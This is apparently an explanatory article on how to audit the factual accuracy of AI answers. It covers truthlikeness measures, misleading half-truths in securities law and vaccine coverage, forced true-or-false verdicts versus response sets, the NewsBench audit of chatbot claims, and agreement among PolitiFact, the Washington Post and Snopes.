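Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Ann forecast a hot, rainy and still day, and Ben forecast a cold, dry and still one. Ann made one mistake and Ben made three. But because Ann correctly forecast heat, her forecast implies the falsehood "It is hot and still", which Ben's does not. Because Ben wrongly forecast cold, his forecast implies the truth "It is windy or cold", which contradicts Ann's. Popper's definition therefore cannot rank Ann above Ben.

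Tichý proposed measuring similarity to the truth instead. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of weather, and the distance of each kind from the truth is the number of features on which it differs from the actual weather. A simple way to score a statement is to average the distances of all the kinds of weather it allows. "Hot and rainy" does not mention wind, so it allows the actual weather, at distance 0, and the same weather without wind, at distance 1.

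| Statement | True or false | Distances of the weather it allows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot, rainy and windy" | True | 0 | 0 |
| "Hot and rainy" | True | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| "Hot, rainy and still" (Ann) | False | 1 | 1 |
| "Hot or cold" | True | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| "Cold, dry and still" (Ben) | False | 3 | 3 |

This ranks Ann above both Ben and someone who said only that the day would be hot or cold, which was bound to be true. A falsehood rate ranks Ann below the person who made that empty claim, because it penalises her claim and not theirs.

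Averaging has some odd results, such as giving the true statement "It is hot or dry" a score of 1.5, slightly worse than the 1.4 for the less informative "It is hot, dry or windy". A deeper problem is that the distances depend on vocabulary. Miller imagined a language with the word "hot" but no words for rain or wind. It has "Minnesotan" for weather that is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" for weather that is either hot and windy or cold and still. Today is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake in English but three in Miller's language, where it becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan". Ben's forecast contains three mistakes in English and one in Miller's language.

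Atomic splitting has the same weakness, because the share of false parts depends on which words the splitter treats as basic. An auditor can reasonably defend using ordinary English to split answers written for English readers. But the percentage then depends partly on the language, so an auditor should not treat it as an exact measure of how wrong a sentence is.

### Half-truths and silence in US law

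Truthlikeness is lower for statements that leave more open, but it does not distinguish harmless omissions from misleading ones. Every answer leaves something out, so an auditor needs to know which omissions mislead. US law makes this distinction for companies' statements to investors. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements of material facts, and it also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading.

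Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a UN agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing among other things that a regulation had obliged Macquarie to disclose the threat to its business.

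In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that breaking a duty to disclose information does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5(b). The rule covers *half-truths*, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information, but not *pure omissions*, where a speaker is silent and nothing gives the silence a particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. She also cited the example of a seller who tells a buyer about two possible new roads near a property, but not about a third that might cut through it.

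An auditor could apply the same distinction to a model's answers. If a user asks what a painkiller treats, an answer that leaves out side effects is a pure omission. If the user asks about side effects and the answer lists nausea and headaches but not liver damage, the answer is a half-truth, because the user will assume the list includes the most serious risks. The auditor has to identify the statement that the missing fact would correct, so that raters don't mark down an answer for everything it might have mentioned.

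The Court declined to decide when a statement is misleading enough to be a half-truth, so the case does not provide a test for difficult examples. US law also does not always excuse silence. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 makes companies liable if they leave required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file before selling securities to the public. Auditors could likewise list in advance the facts that answers on certain topics must include, and count any that are missing.

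### Accurate stories that discouraged vaccination

Misleading truths can do more damage than falsehoods if more people see them. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much different kinds of stories reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they tested how the headlines of 130 stories affected people's intention to get the vaccine. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021, accounting for how many people had seen each one.

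CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news article from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that links flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation received 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. Flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged stories that suggested the vaccine was harmful, about 46 times as much. The flagged links were more persuasive to those who saw them, but the unflagged stories had a larger total effect because far more people saw them.

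One *Chicago Tribune* story had more than 50 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together. Its headline reported that "a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating why. If the headline is split into atomic claims, its falsehood rate is zero. Yet many readers could conclude that the vaccine killed the doctor, which the headline does not state, and it omits how rare such deaths were among vaccinated people.

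The figure of 46 needs some caution because the researchers measured intentions to get vaccinated, not vaccinations, and predicted the effects of most links instead of testing them. "Unflagged" also means only that fact-checkers had not marked a story as false, so the group may include some inaccurate stories and some that were sceptical but fair. Even a much smaller ratio would be a problem for audits, because a falsehood rate excludes accurate claims that mislead and is not weighted by how many people read each claim.

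### Predicting what readers will conclude

If an audit covers misleading truths, raters have to judge what an answer will lead readers to believe. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports. In one example, a post gives accurate US poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies. It encourages readers to conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it, but gives too little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes, which also affected the figures.

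Yi collected 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had investigated and recorded how each one misled, if it did.

| How the message misleads | Share of misleading messages |
|---|---|
| It encourages a conclusion that the evidence does not support | 24.8% |
| It exaggerates or distorts quantities | 22.8% |
| It omits or selects facts | 17.6% |
| It contains invented or altered material | 16.1% |
| It puts real material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
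| It credits words or actions to the wrong source | 7.5% |

These shares describe what fact-checkers chose to investigate, mostly from politicians and social media, so they are not estimates for AI answers.

Yi then gave five language models each message with a short description of its context, but without the fact-check. The models wrote the conclusion a reader would probably draw and chose the mechanism from seven options, the six in the table and "not misleading". Between 84% and 97% of their conclusions fully matched the reference answers. They were much worse at choosing the mechanism. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each option equal weight, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.52 and the worst scored 0.17. For omission alone, the best score was 0.46, probably because a model that has not seen the evidence cannot easily tell that a fact is missing.

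The two results use different scales, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. The scores for readers' conclusions may also be too high. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models tested, drafted the reference answers, and people then checked them, but Yi did not survey readers. The description of the context also sometimes gave strong hints. For a governor's post about record credit card debt, it mentioned that he was blaming President Biden's economic policies.

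Still, an auditor may not need to know the mechanism. A model could write down the conclusion that an answer encourages, and a few ordinary readers could confirm that they would draw it. Raters could then check that conclusion against the evidence like any other claim. For the stroke pill, they would check the claim "This pill will help many of the people who take it."

False alarms are the greater risk. Only 63 of Yi's messages were clearly not misleading, and four of the five models scored below 0.2 at recognising them. Most claims in an ordinary audit are probably not misleading. If 20 claims in 1,000 were misleading and a model wrongly flagged a tenth of the others, it would produce 98 false alarms, nearly five times the number of real cases. Auditors therefore cannot add a model's flags directly to the falsehood rate, but they can use the flags to choose which claims to show to readers.

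## Forced true-or-false verdicts

Raters may agree that the claim about the stroke pill is accurate and that it misleads people, but if an audit has only two labels, they must call it "true" or "false". A rating task that requires picking exactly one option is a *forced choice*. Many audits use forced choices, for good reasons.

### The case for two labels

The argument for binary verdicts has four premises and a conclusion:

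1. People use falsehood rates to compare models with each other and with earlier versions.
2. A comparison needs a count that means the same thing each time.
3. "False" has a more widely shared meaning than labels such as "half true".
4. Every extra label gives a company somewhere to move its model's false claims.
5. Auditors should therefore make raters choose between "true" and "false".

Finer labels make comparison harder. According to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), fact-checkers have moved from true-or-false labels to more detailed ones without agreeing on a common set. An auditor who uses "half true" also has to decide how many half-truths equal one falsehood, instead of just counting the true and false claims.

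NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false information on news topics 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard gets clear verdicts partly through its choice of claims. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten "provably false" claims that were spreading online. Choosing such claims keeps disputed ones out of the audit, but the audit does not measure how often a model's own statements are false.

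When there are only two labels, a company that objects to a "false" verdict has to argue that the claim is true, which is harder than arguing that it is "contested" or "partly true". Raters also cannot avoid a difficult decision by choosing a middle label.

Supporters can also cite high agreement between raters, but researchers have often removed much of the doubt before measuring agreement. The raters in *CAAFC* (2026) chose the stronger of two pieces of evidence, then used only that piece to label a claim true or false. Kappa between their majority verdict and the unanimous verdict of several language models was 0.946, but requiring the models to be unanimous probably favoured easy claims. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two AI graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Most of the disagreements involved responses that one grader had labelled "partially" or "other", and the researchers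 excluded those labels from their analysis.

Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 of the Japanese claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. Both saw the passage behind the original verdict, so they did not have to find or choose the evidence.

### The case against

Binary verdicts are comparable only if raters resolve their doubts in the same way. Suppose three raters judge each of 1,000 claims and the majority decides. Ten of the claims are plainly false, and every rater finds both labels reasonable for another 30. Even if the raters' opinions of the claims stay the same, the falsehood rate depends on how they choose when in doubt. If they flip a coin, about 15 of the 30 claims are labeled "false" and the rate is 2.5%. If they choose "false" only one time in five, the rate is 1.3%, and if they choose it four times in five, it is 3.7%.

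AI judges differ in this way too. *Peerify* (2026) had GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 800 claims by peer reviewers under identical instructions. Claude was systematically more cautious, and on one part of the data it downgraded many claims from "supported" to "partially supported" or "not supported". With only two labels, each partly supported claim would have to be marked either "supported" or "not supported", and the falsehood rate would depend on which model the auditor used.

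Forced verdicts can also hide doubtful claims in the answer key. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), researchers used AI judges to search fact-checking test sets for labels that looked wrong or ambiguous. Five of the researchers then checked the suspicious cases by hand. They agreed on only 52.4% of them and set aside 159 examples as ambiguous. A fact-checking model would have lost marks for giving the other reasonable answer to any of these examples.

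A single verdict also omits information readers need. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked chatbots questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of the questions and scores the answers on five criteria, including factuality and timeliness. Several chatbots stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Readers can't learn from a verdict of "true" or "false" that such an answer is correct for one part of the UK but not for the rest.

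Some critics say that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes OpenAI researchers' argument that common tests reward guessing over declining to answer. This is a good objection to tests that count correct answers, because a model that guesses might earn a mark it could not get by declining. It applies less to a falsehood rate, which counts only false claims, because a model can lower that rate by declining to answer.

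### Two claims with the same split

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model what a forced choice leaves out. A rater's *response set* contains every option that the rater considers reasonable. With two labels, there are three possible response sets: only "true", only "false", and both. The forced choices are the response sets multiplied by a matrix that describes how raters break ties:

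O = Fθ

Here θ lists the share of raters with each response set, and O lists the share who pick each label. Each entry in the matrix F is the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given label. If raters who accept both labels pick "true" with probability t, the matrix is:

| | Accepts only "true" | Accepts only "false" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "true" | 1 | 0 | t |
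| Picks "false" | 0 | 1 | 1 − t |

The share of raters who pick "true" is therefore the share who accept only "true", plus t times the share who accept both.

Suppose nutrition researchers rate the claim that eating an egg every day raises the risk of heart disease. Half accept only "true" and half accept only "false". They then rate "Most countries tax sugary drinks", knowing that 105 of 195 countries do. Each researcher finds both labels reasonable and flips a coin to choose, so t is 0.5.

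| | Egg claim | Sugary drinks claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "true" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept only "false" | 50% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 100% |
| Pick "true" | 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% | 0% + 0.5 × 100% = 50% |
| Pick "false" | 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% | 0% + 0.5 × 100% = 50% |

The labels look the same, but the opinions behind them are very different. Half the researchers will think the auditor's verdict on the egg claim is wrong, whichever it is, while nobody would object to either verdict on sugary drinks.

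Auditors could reveal the difference by asking the same raters again, rather than by hiring more, but few pay for a second round. If the raters have forgotten their first answers, they will repeat their verdicts on eggs but reverse about half of their verdicts on sugary drinks.

### When forced choices reveal what raters think

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the response sets if and only if the rating task is *fully specified*. A task is fully specified if raters have a rule for choosing when more than one option is reasonable, and if each possible response set leads to a different option. One way to achieve this is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both other labels are reasonable.

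The proof depends on the columns of F. The column for raters who accept only "true" is (1, 0), and the column for those who accept only "false" is (0, 1). The column for raters who accept both is

(t, 1 − t) = t × (1, 0) + (1 − t) × (0, 1)

Even if an auditor knows t, the probability that a rater who accepts both labels will answer "true", forced verdicts can't distinguish these raters from the rest. Their column is a mixture of the other two, so replacing 100 of them with 100t raters who accept only "true" and 100(1 − t) who accept only "false" would not change the expected totals. If the labels split 50–50 and t is 0.5, the share of raters who accept both could be anything from 0% to 100%.

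If each response set has its own option, every column has a single 1 in a different row. The auditor can then read the response sets directly from the labels.

The theorem assumes that raters make no slips. Guerdan and colleagues' full model represents slips with a second matrix, E, so that O = F(Eθ). The model also assumes that all raters who accept both labels for a given claim choose "true" with the same probability, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold for real raters. If some raters always resolve doubt in favour of "true" and others in favour of "false", the auditor has even less chance of working backwards from the labels.

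### Choosing an AI judge from forced choices

Auditors who use an AI judge usually test it against human raters first and keep the judge that agrees with them best. Guerdan and colleagues give a numerical example of how this can go wrong. Here it is with their two options renamed "true" and "false":

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "true" is reasonable | 40% | 40% | 0% |
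| Only "false" is reasonable | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Both are reasonable | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Label picked when both are reasonable | "False" | "True" | "True" |
| Picks "true" | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Judge A has the same response sets as the people and differs only in how it breaks ties. Judge B never rates "true" as the only reasonable label, although 40% of people do. Yet an auditor would choose Judge B, because its forced choices match the people's exactly.

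To find out how often this matters, the researchers took 11 rating tasks from existing collections, covering properties such as toxicity, fluency and whether a summary is consistent with its source. Eight language models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, served as judges. The researchers sampled each model's ratings ten times per item, using one prompt that asked for a single option and another that asked for every reasonable option.

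They then picked the judge that scored best on each of several measures of agreement and tested these judges on two tasks. One was deciding which outputs to filter out. The other was estimating what share of outputs have a certain property, as an auditor does when estimating a falsehood rate. Judges selected for their agreement with forced choices often performed worse than the best available judge. In an earlier experiment, in which five models rated toxicity, the usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by taking response sets into account.

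The AI judges broke ties very differently. Guerdan and colleagues measured this with β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing the judge by that measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate.

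The collections contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They assumed a value of β for people, worked out what response sets it would imply, and repeated this across the range of values they had measured in the AI judges. Nobody knows which of these values is right for people.

The size of the problem depends heavily on β. When people's β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, one measure that compares the full split of forced choices did almost as well as measures based on response sets, but it fell behind at higher values. Part of the response-set measures' advantage comes from the simulation's design, because the researchers calculated them with the same β they used to simulate the people, or with an estimate based on a small sample of simulated ratings. The simulation also assumed that someone who labelled a summary "inconsistent" might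 have accepted "consistent" too, but that someone who labelled it "consistent" would never have accepted "inconsistent".

Evidence is mixed on whether people's response sets usually contain more than one option. Raters who are allowed to choose several labels for a sentence pair usually choose only one, which suggests that most sets contain a single option. But when Liu and colleagues showed people the different readings of an ambiguous sentence, nearly all of them accepted each genuine reading. Response sets may therefore depend on how the auditor asks.

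In a separate experiment with simulated people and 50 simulated judges, the direction of tie-breaking mattered most. All the measures of agreement selected good judges when people and judges broke ties in the same direction, but measures based on majority labels selected poor ones when the directions were opposite. Fully specifying the task solved this problem and saved money, because one rating per item then worked as well as three ratings per item on a task that left ties open.

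### NewsBench and the benefit of the doubt

An auditor who wants to keep two labels can add a tie-break rule for doubtful claims. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule in an audit of AI answers about political news for the evaluation company Forum AI. The audit put 3,135 prompts to four models with web search. About half the prompts came from sites where people discuss politics, such as Reddit. Experts wrote another 750, and the rest were synthetic.

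A language model extracted the checkable claims from each answer. A filter kept only claims that could stand alone, were specific enough to check, made one assertion and were faithful to the answer. Experts with fact-checking experience wrote the standard for judging them. Raters saw each claim with its prompt, full answer and date, then checked it against outside sources. They could answer "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted the claim. They had to mark all other claims "true", including ambiguous ones and those on which people legitimately disagree.

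An AI judge applied this standard to the full set of roughly 12,500 answers.

| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | False-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 13.86 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.47 | 3.07% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.00 | 3.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.03 | 4.30% |

The false-claim rate is the percentage of an answer's claims that the judge marked false, averaged across answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. A larger share of Grok's answers than of Claude's contains an error, but Grok's false-claim rate is lower.

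Even with the tie-break rule, agreement among the experts was low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51) on a test set of about 300 claims. If the experts marked about a fifth of the claims false, two of them would disagree on roughly one claim in five. Agreement was much higher on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) and on what type of source it cited (0.83).

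The experts' written reasoning also showed that most of the disagreement came from how strictly they applied the standard, not from different views of the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. A lenient rater might accept calls for reform from large groups of countries as enough. A strict one might want statements from at least 97 of the UN's 193 members, and might point out that a country can ask for a seat on the Council without calling it illegitimate.

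The tie-break rule seems to favour "true" here, since it is hard to prove that most states do not say this. But the rule allows "false" only for *clear* contradictions, and "clear" is vague. Raters can still disagree about whether the evidence against the claim is clear enough, even if they no longer have to decide whether the claim is true.

Strictness also affects verdicts on claims that look precise. One model wrote that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts marked the claim true and the AI judge marked it false. The claim is false if read literally, but a lenient rater may have taken "all" loosely, as people often do in conversation.

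Some of the errors listed in Forum AI's launch post, *Introducing NewsBench*, are hard to dispute. Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations to a congressman who had died months earlier. But the post also lists Grok's statement that, according to US assessments, Iran had no "effective" navy, air force or advanced air defences still operating. Forum AI counts this as an error because public reports described these forces as degraded, not erased. A rater could argue that the statement is true because a badly degraded navy is not effective.

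### The disputed "false" flags

Because the experts often disagreed, senior experts decided the final labels for the test set. The AI judge matched these labels on 74% of claims. Forum AI advertises 86% agreement between its judges and its experts, but 86% is the paper's score for neutrality.

Wilde and colleagues publish only averages for the judge's accuracy, but these imply that it marked about a quarter of the true claims in the test set as false. It cannot have made this error as often in the full audit, where it marked at most 4.3% of any model's claims false on average. Either the test claims were much harder than ordinary ones or the judge behaved differently in the two settings, so the test does not show how accurate the published rates are.

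Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. They found that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was identifiably ambiguous, as with "all restrictions". Including the "false" verdicts that the experts had originally agreed with, Wilde and colleagues conclude that roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

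This figure is more generous than NewsBench's own rule, under which ambiguous claims should be judged "true". A "false" verdict on an ambiguous claim is therefore a mistake under the rule, even if the judge could defend it. Wilde and colleagues do not say how many of the 60% were false and how many were ambiguous.

The two percentages do show how much is at stake. If the experts agreed from the start with a share a of all the judge's "false" verdicts, then

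a + 0.6 × (1 − a) = 0.85

which makes a about 62%. The other 38% were disputed. If every disputed claim counted as true, and the disputed share were the same for each model, ChatGPT's rate would fall from 0.85% to about 0.5%, Gemini's from 3.07% to 1.9%, Grok's from 3.62% to 2.3% and Claude's from 4.30% to 2.7%. Wilde and colleagues do not give the share for each model. If Claude's flags were disputed much more often than Gemini's, the two could change places.

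ChatGPT's lead is large enough to remain after this correction, but the choice of judge may also have inflated it. The factuality judge was built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also wrote ChatGPT's answers. A judge may be less likely to flag a loose phrase that it would have used itself. Forum AI could test for this by repeating the audit with a judge from another company, or by publishing the share of disputed flags for each model.

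### What a tie-break rule settles

A tie-break rule settles what raters should do when they know they are in doubt. In Guerdan and colleagues' model, NewsBench's rule sets t to 1, because every rater who accepts both labels must pick "true". If raters follow the rule, "false" always means that the rater considered no other label reasonable. This improves on leaving each rater to break ties by habit, and it makes a "false" verdict easier to defend.

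When doubtful claims are counted as true, the "true" verdicts mix well-established claims with contested and vague ones. Suppose two models each make 1,000 claims, of which 10 are plainly false. Another 30 of the first model's claims are doubtful, compared with 300 of the second's. Both models have a falsehood rate of 1%, but the second gives its readers far more statements they cannot rely on.

Under this rule, raters must also mark inventions that nobody can check as true. Suppose a model writes that a mayor privately regretted building a bridge, and no record of the mayor's private views exists. No evidence contradicts the claim, so a rater must answer "true". But Wilde and colleagues also describe the raters' task as deciding whether available evidence supports a claim, and this one would fail that test. The two descriptions lead to the same verdict on most claims, but to opposite verdicts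 when there is no evidence.

Amatya and colleagues instead told people checking 300 automatic labels to choose "irrelevant" if they were unsure. An auditor who scores only relevant claims would drop those doubtful claims from the count. For the model with 10 false and 30 doubtful claims in 1,000, the falsehood rate would be 10 in 970, or slightly over 1%. Counting the doubtful claims as "false" would make it 4%. Rates from audits with different rules for doubtful claims are therefore not comparable, even if both audits use only two labels.

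The best rule depends on the audit's purpose. If a company is likely to challenge each "false" verdict in public, it is sensible to count a claim as false only when the evidence clearly contradicts it. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions might want the opposite rule, counting a claim as false unless the evidence clearly supports it. A company that can choose the rule after seeing the ratings can pick the one that gives it the lowest falsehood rate, so the auditor should publish the rule before rating begins.

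The theorem also suggests an easy way to record raters' doubt. Raters could tick a box whenever they relied on the rule to choose a verdict, which would keep the response set "both" separate in the data while the published verdicts stayed "true" or "false". For the two models with the same 1% rate, the auditor could then report that raters had relied on the rule for 30 verdicts on one model and 300 on the other.

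## Graded truth scales

Ticking a box records that a rater was in doubt, but not how much is wrong with the claim. A graded scale does record this, but the auditor has to decide what the levels measure and, to calculate a falsehood rate, which levels count as false.

### PolitiFact's levels and the Pinocchios

The best-known scales come from American journalists who check politicians' claims. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), a writer recommends one of six ratings and a panel of at least three editors decides. At *The Washington Post*, the columnist Glenn Kessler gave misleading claims one to four "Pinocchios" and, rarely, gave a completely truthful claim a "Geppetto Checkmark". The table pairs PolitiFact's levels with the definitions in *The Fact Checker Rating System*, on Kessler's website.

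| PolitiFact | Meaning | Fact Checker | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | Geppetto Checkmark | The whole truth |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | One Pinocchio | Selective or exaggerated, but no outright falsehood |
| Half True | Partially accurate, but leaves out important details or context | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations, perhaps with some factual error |
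| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error or obvious contradictions |
| False, or Pants on Fire if also ridiculous | Not accurate | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |

The paired ratings match only loosely. A claim can receive Two Pinocchios without containing any error, but a "Half True" claim is only partially accurate. Definitions also change over time. An older PolitiFact definition of "Half True" described claims that were accurate but left out important details, so a claim with one true half and one false half did not fit.

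In *2026 census*, a count of the world's fact-checking projects, Ryan (2026) reports that the *Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after Kessler took a buyout in July 2025. Ryan also reports that some local American newsrooms have started writing "fact briefs", which answer a factual question with yes or no.

### Four quantities on one scale

PolitiFact says its scale reflects the "relative accuracy" of a statement, but its rules use at least three quantities, and raters may well have a fourth in mind.

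| Quantity | Related PolitiFact rule | Claim with a problem of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true parts | Editors check each part of a compound statement, then rate the whole | Four facts about Marie Curie, one of them wrong |
| Closeness to the truth | None, though "ridiculous" claims get a lower rating | "The Eiffel Tower is 320 metres tall" (it is 330) |
| Strength of evidence | The speaker has the burden of proof | A mayor privately regretted building a bridge |
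| Power to mislead | Missing facts can lower the rating of an accurate claim | "This pill halves the risk of a stroke" |

The claim about the pill is accurate but omits how small the original risk was. If a rater considers the original risk "additional information", the claim is "Mostly True". If the rater considers it an "important detail", the claim looks "Half True", and if the rater considers it a "critical fact", the claim looks "Mostly False". Raters who agree on every fact about the pill could therefore choose different levels.

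An essay in the Columbia Journalism Review objects that nobody can calculate the percentage of truth in a statement. Kessler told the magazine that he could spend hours debating whether a claim deserved three Pinocchios or four. But a scale does not need percentages as long as raters can rank claims from better to worse. Mixing different quantities on one scale is a more serious problem because it makes even the ranking unclear. Raters have no rule for deciding whether the wrong date in Curie's biography is worse than the missing risk figure for the pill.

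An auditor can avoid this by rating each quantity separately, as Full Fact does with its five criteria. Separate ratings also show which kind of problem a model has. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement. On a single scale, those answers could receive the same rating as answers with wrong facts.

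### Adjacent ratings that became opposites

Each fact-checking organisation publishes one rating per claim, so researchers measure agreement by finding claims that two organisations both checked. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), who later reused the data, Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Fact Checker articles about statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Two raters compared the titles and found 77 claims that both organisations had checked.

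The organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on claims in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range. The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, reports that the organisations gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of the 77 claims (64%), with a kappa of 0.47. Some extra disagreement is expected in the middle of any scale, because a rater who is one step off can land on either side of "Half True" but on only one side of "True" or "False".

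An earlier draft of the study attracted headlines for its finding that 14 of 70 claims had "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter (2017), the news site of a journalism institute, examined the draft's tables and found no claim that one organisation had rated completely true and the other completely false. The "opposites" appeared because Lim had merged the five levels into two groups, so ratings only one level apart could end up on opposite sides. "Half True" and Two Pinocchios went into the upper group, and "Mostly False" and Three Pinocchios into the lower one.

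The objection is correct, but it accounts for only about half of the cases. Poynter counted 15 "opposites", not 14. Four paired PolitiFact's "Mostly False" with Two Pinocchios, and three paired "Half True" with Three Pinocchios. These are the only pairings of neighbouring levels on opposite sides of the line, so the ratings in the other eight cases were at least two levels apart.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how Lim matched the scales. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter that One Pinocchio could correspond to either "Mostly True" or "Half True", and Two Pinocchios to either "Half True" or "Mostly False".

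### One conflict in 749 claims

Lee and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023). They used software to match 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site that investigates rumours, with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. Both sites gave the same rating to 521 (69.6%) of the 749 Snopes claims with a match. Merging "False" with "Mostly False" and "True" with "Mostly True" raised agreement only to 74.2%.

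They next read the 228 pairs whose original ratings differed and looked for the reason.

| Reason for the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more labels | 98 | "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" have no PolitiFact equivalent |
| The sites focused on different things | 59 | A 21% pay rise for Congress was "False" on Snopes but "Mostly False" on PolitiFact, because office budgets had risen |
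| The claims were not the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot, or only one died that day |
| One site checked later | 13 | A claim that the rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine before his heart attack went from "Unproven" to "False" in three days |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship, which Snopes took to mean immigrants and PolitiFact any American |

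Lee and colleagues conclude that only one of the 749 matched claims had truly conflicting verdicts, but two sites can give different ratings without contradicting each other. The 57 pairs with different claims should be excluded, which leaves 692. If the 98 differences in labels count as agreement, the sites agreed on 619 of these, or 89%. To reach nearly 100%, an auditor would also have to excuse the differences in focus and timing. The differences in timing are reasonable to excuse because new evidence had appeared, but the differences in focus are less so, because a graded scale requires raters to judge such things as how much an increase in office budgets matters to a claim about pay.

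### Trump's statements and campaign advertisements

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post* in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. They took 513 statements that Donald Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated "Half True" or worse, and found 77.4% of them in the *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump statements.

For statements rated on both scales, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. Nearly all "Pants on Fire" statements had high Pinocchio ratings, but the Pinocchio ratings for "Half True" statements looked random. Most differences were of one level, but some were larger, as with Trump's claim "I've won awards on environmental protection." The *Post* gave it Four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because Trump had received an award for donating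 land in New York State.

A correlation is an imperfect measure of agreement, since it would be 1 even if the *Post* were always exactly one level harsher than PolitiFact. The correlation here is also probably lower than it would be across the whole scale, because the comparison left out true statements, on which the organisations might easily have agreed.

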